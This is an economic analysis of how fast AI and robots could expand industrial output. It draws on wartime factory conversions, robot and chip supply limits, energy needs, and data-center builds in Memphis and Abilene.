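If AI took over office work, it could create a new kind of slack. A factory that hires a carpenter in a fully employed economy leaves somebody's house unfinished, but if it hires an accountant whose job an AI now does, the accounts still get done. The accountant counts as slack even if the economy was at full employment a year earlier.

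Between 1940 and 1944, 7.5 million Americans left unemployment or relief jobs, which would correspond to about 24 million people in today's larger labor force. Roughly 70 million Americans work in management and professional jobs, so AI would have to displace about a third of them to free up that many workers. The displacement would have to happen before or during the expansion for those workers to contribute to it.

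Not all of them would take factory jobs. Many would be older, live far from the new plants, or prefer to live on savings or government payments. Davidson and Hadshar's doubling of the manual workforce is also less plausible for the world than for rich countries, since most of the world's workers already do manual jobs. But training might be less of an obstacle than it once was. Wartime welders needed a few weeks of training, and an AI that watched every weld and pointed out mistakes might shorten that, though welders would still need hands-on practice.

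Robots could add much more labor, but not right away. If a humanoid could do a person's job around the clock, it would replace three workers on eight-hour shifts. At that rate, all the humanoids made in 2025 would replace about 48,000 people, fewer than a single large carmaker employs. Making ten million a year would add the equivalent of 30 million workers annually, more than twice the number now working in American factories. Denain and Rivière therefore expect robots to speed up robot production only after the first few waves. Those first waves need human workers and conventional suppliers, and they depend on existing factories more than any other part of the ramp does.

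AI could also shorten design and retooling by doing much of the kind of tool design that slowed Ford's wartime conversion. An AI review of the Army's plans for Mesquite might have shown that the Turkish production line suited a different shell. Todd guesses that a superintelligence could make a ramp 2 to 10 times as fast as past ones.

How much AI speeds up a conversion depends on which steps it shortens. Suppose a conversion takes 12 months: three to design the line, six to wait for machines, and three to install and test them. If AI does the design in a few days and halves the time for installation and testing, the conversion still takes about seven and a half months. To finish ten times as fast, the company would have to get its machines within weeks, which is possible only if they are already in stock or the machine makers speed up too.

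### Shortages that extra labor would not relieve

In the long run, more labor can relieve almost any industrial shortage, because people or robots can build the machines that make the missing part. During a ramp, the time this takes matters. Reducer makers need precise grinding and cutting machines, which someone has to build first. The builders of those machines face the same choice as the toolmakers of 1941, who could make machines for their customers or for their own factories. More workers could run existing machines for more hours, but only until those machines were running day and night.

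Denain and Rivière are fairly optimistic about reducers. The parts need tolerances measured in micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) but no clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding quickly. Chip production is harder to expand. No car factory can convert to making advanced processors, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took about three and a half years from starting construction to volume production at its first plant in Arizona. According to the Federal Reserve, American output of semiconductors and related parts rose 19.9 percent in the year to September 2026, a rate at which it would double in just under four years. Robots would also compete for chips with the data centers that run their AI.

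Energy would limit a very large expansion. Three years of production at 844 million robots a year would put 2.5 billion robots to work. At 0.3 kilowatts each, Todd's figure for Optimus, they would use about 760 gigawatts if they ran continuously, around a fifth of the world's current electricity consumption. Each year's new robots would also need nearly all of the 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries that the world now makes in a year, assuming 2.3 kilowatt-hours per robot, the size that Tesla gave for an early Optimus. More labor could build power stations and battery plants, but that would take time and require turbines, transformers and minerals.

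Some delays have little to do with labor. A company can speed up a test of whether a gear will last three years by running the gear under heavy loads, but it can't skip the test. A regulator may need months to approve a plant, a mine or a power line. Governments can shorten approvals in an emergency, as they did for Covid vaccines, if the public accepts the risk. People may be less willing to accept it for machines that threaten their jobs.

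### An old appliance factory and a bare site in Texas

Data centers, already part of an AI-driven expansion, show how much an existing building can help. In 2024 Musk's AI company, xAI, turned a closed Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis into a data center. xAI says it had 100,000 Nvidia processors running by early September, 122 days after it began work. It doubled that number in another 92 days. The factory had stood empty, so it counts as slack, and converting it displaced no appliance production.

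The developer Crusoe started work on a comparable project on open land near Abilene, Texas, in June 2024. A year later, Oracle began installing the first Nvidia processors there for OpenAI. The existing building in Memphis may have saved about eight months, but it doesn't account for the whole difference, because the companies also worked differently. Crusoe planned a far larger site, with eight buildings and about 1,200 megawatts of power, whereas xAI's first 100,000 processors needed about 150 megawatts.

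The grid could at first supply the old factory with only about 8 megawatts of that power, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers, which led to a long dispute with local residents over pollution and permits. The factory also had no equipment that could make processors. As at Willow Run and Kokomo, the building was useful, but most of the equipment had to come from elsewhere.

Much of that equipment comes from abroad. The economist Jason Furman points out in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that most of the money spent on building American data centers goes to imports. American workers don't have to make most of the servers, so a country at full employment can expand its data centers faster than its own labor force would allow. Rainey reports that AI investment still helped American manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026, and that builders added 8,000.

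Imports would help expand robot production in the same way. China has the most spare car capacity, builds factories fastest and makes many of the parts, so an American company could buy Chinese gears instead of waiting for American ones. The United States did something similar in 1917, when it equipped its first divisions with French and British guns. That worked because France and Britain had guns to spare and wanted the Americans to have them. China might prefer to keep its gears for its own robots, and the American government might not want to depend on them. Imports also don't add to the world's capacity, so once countries together want more reducers and chips than existing plants can make, somebody has to build new plants.
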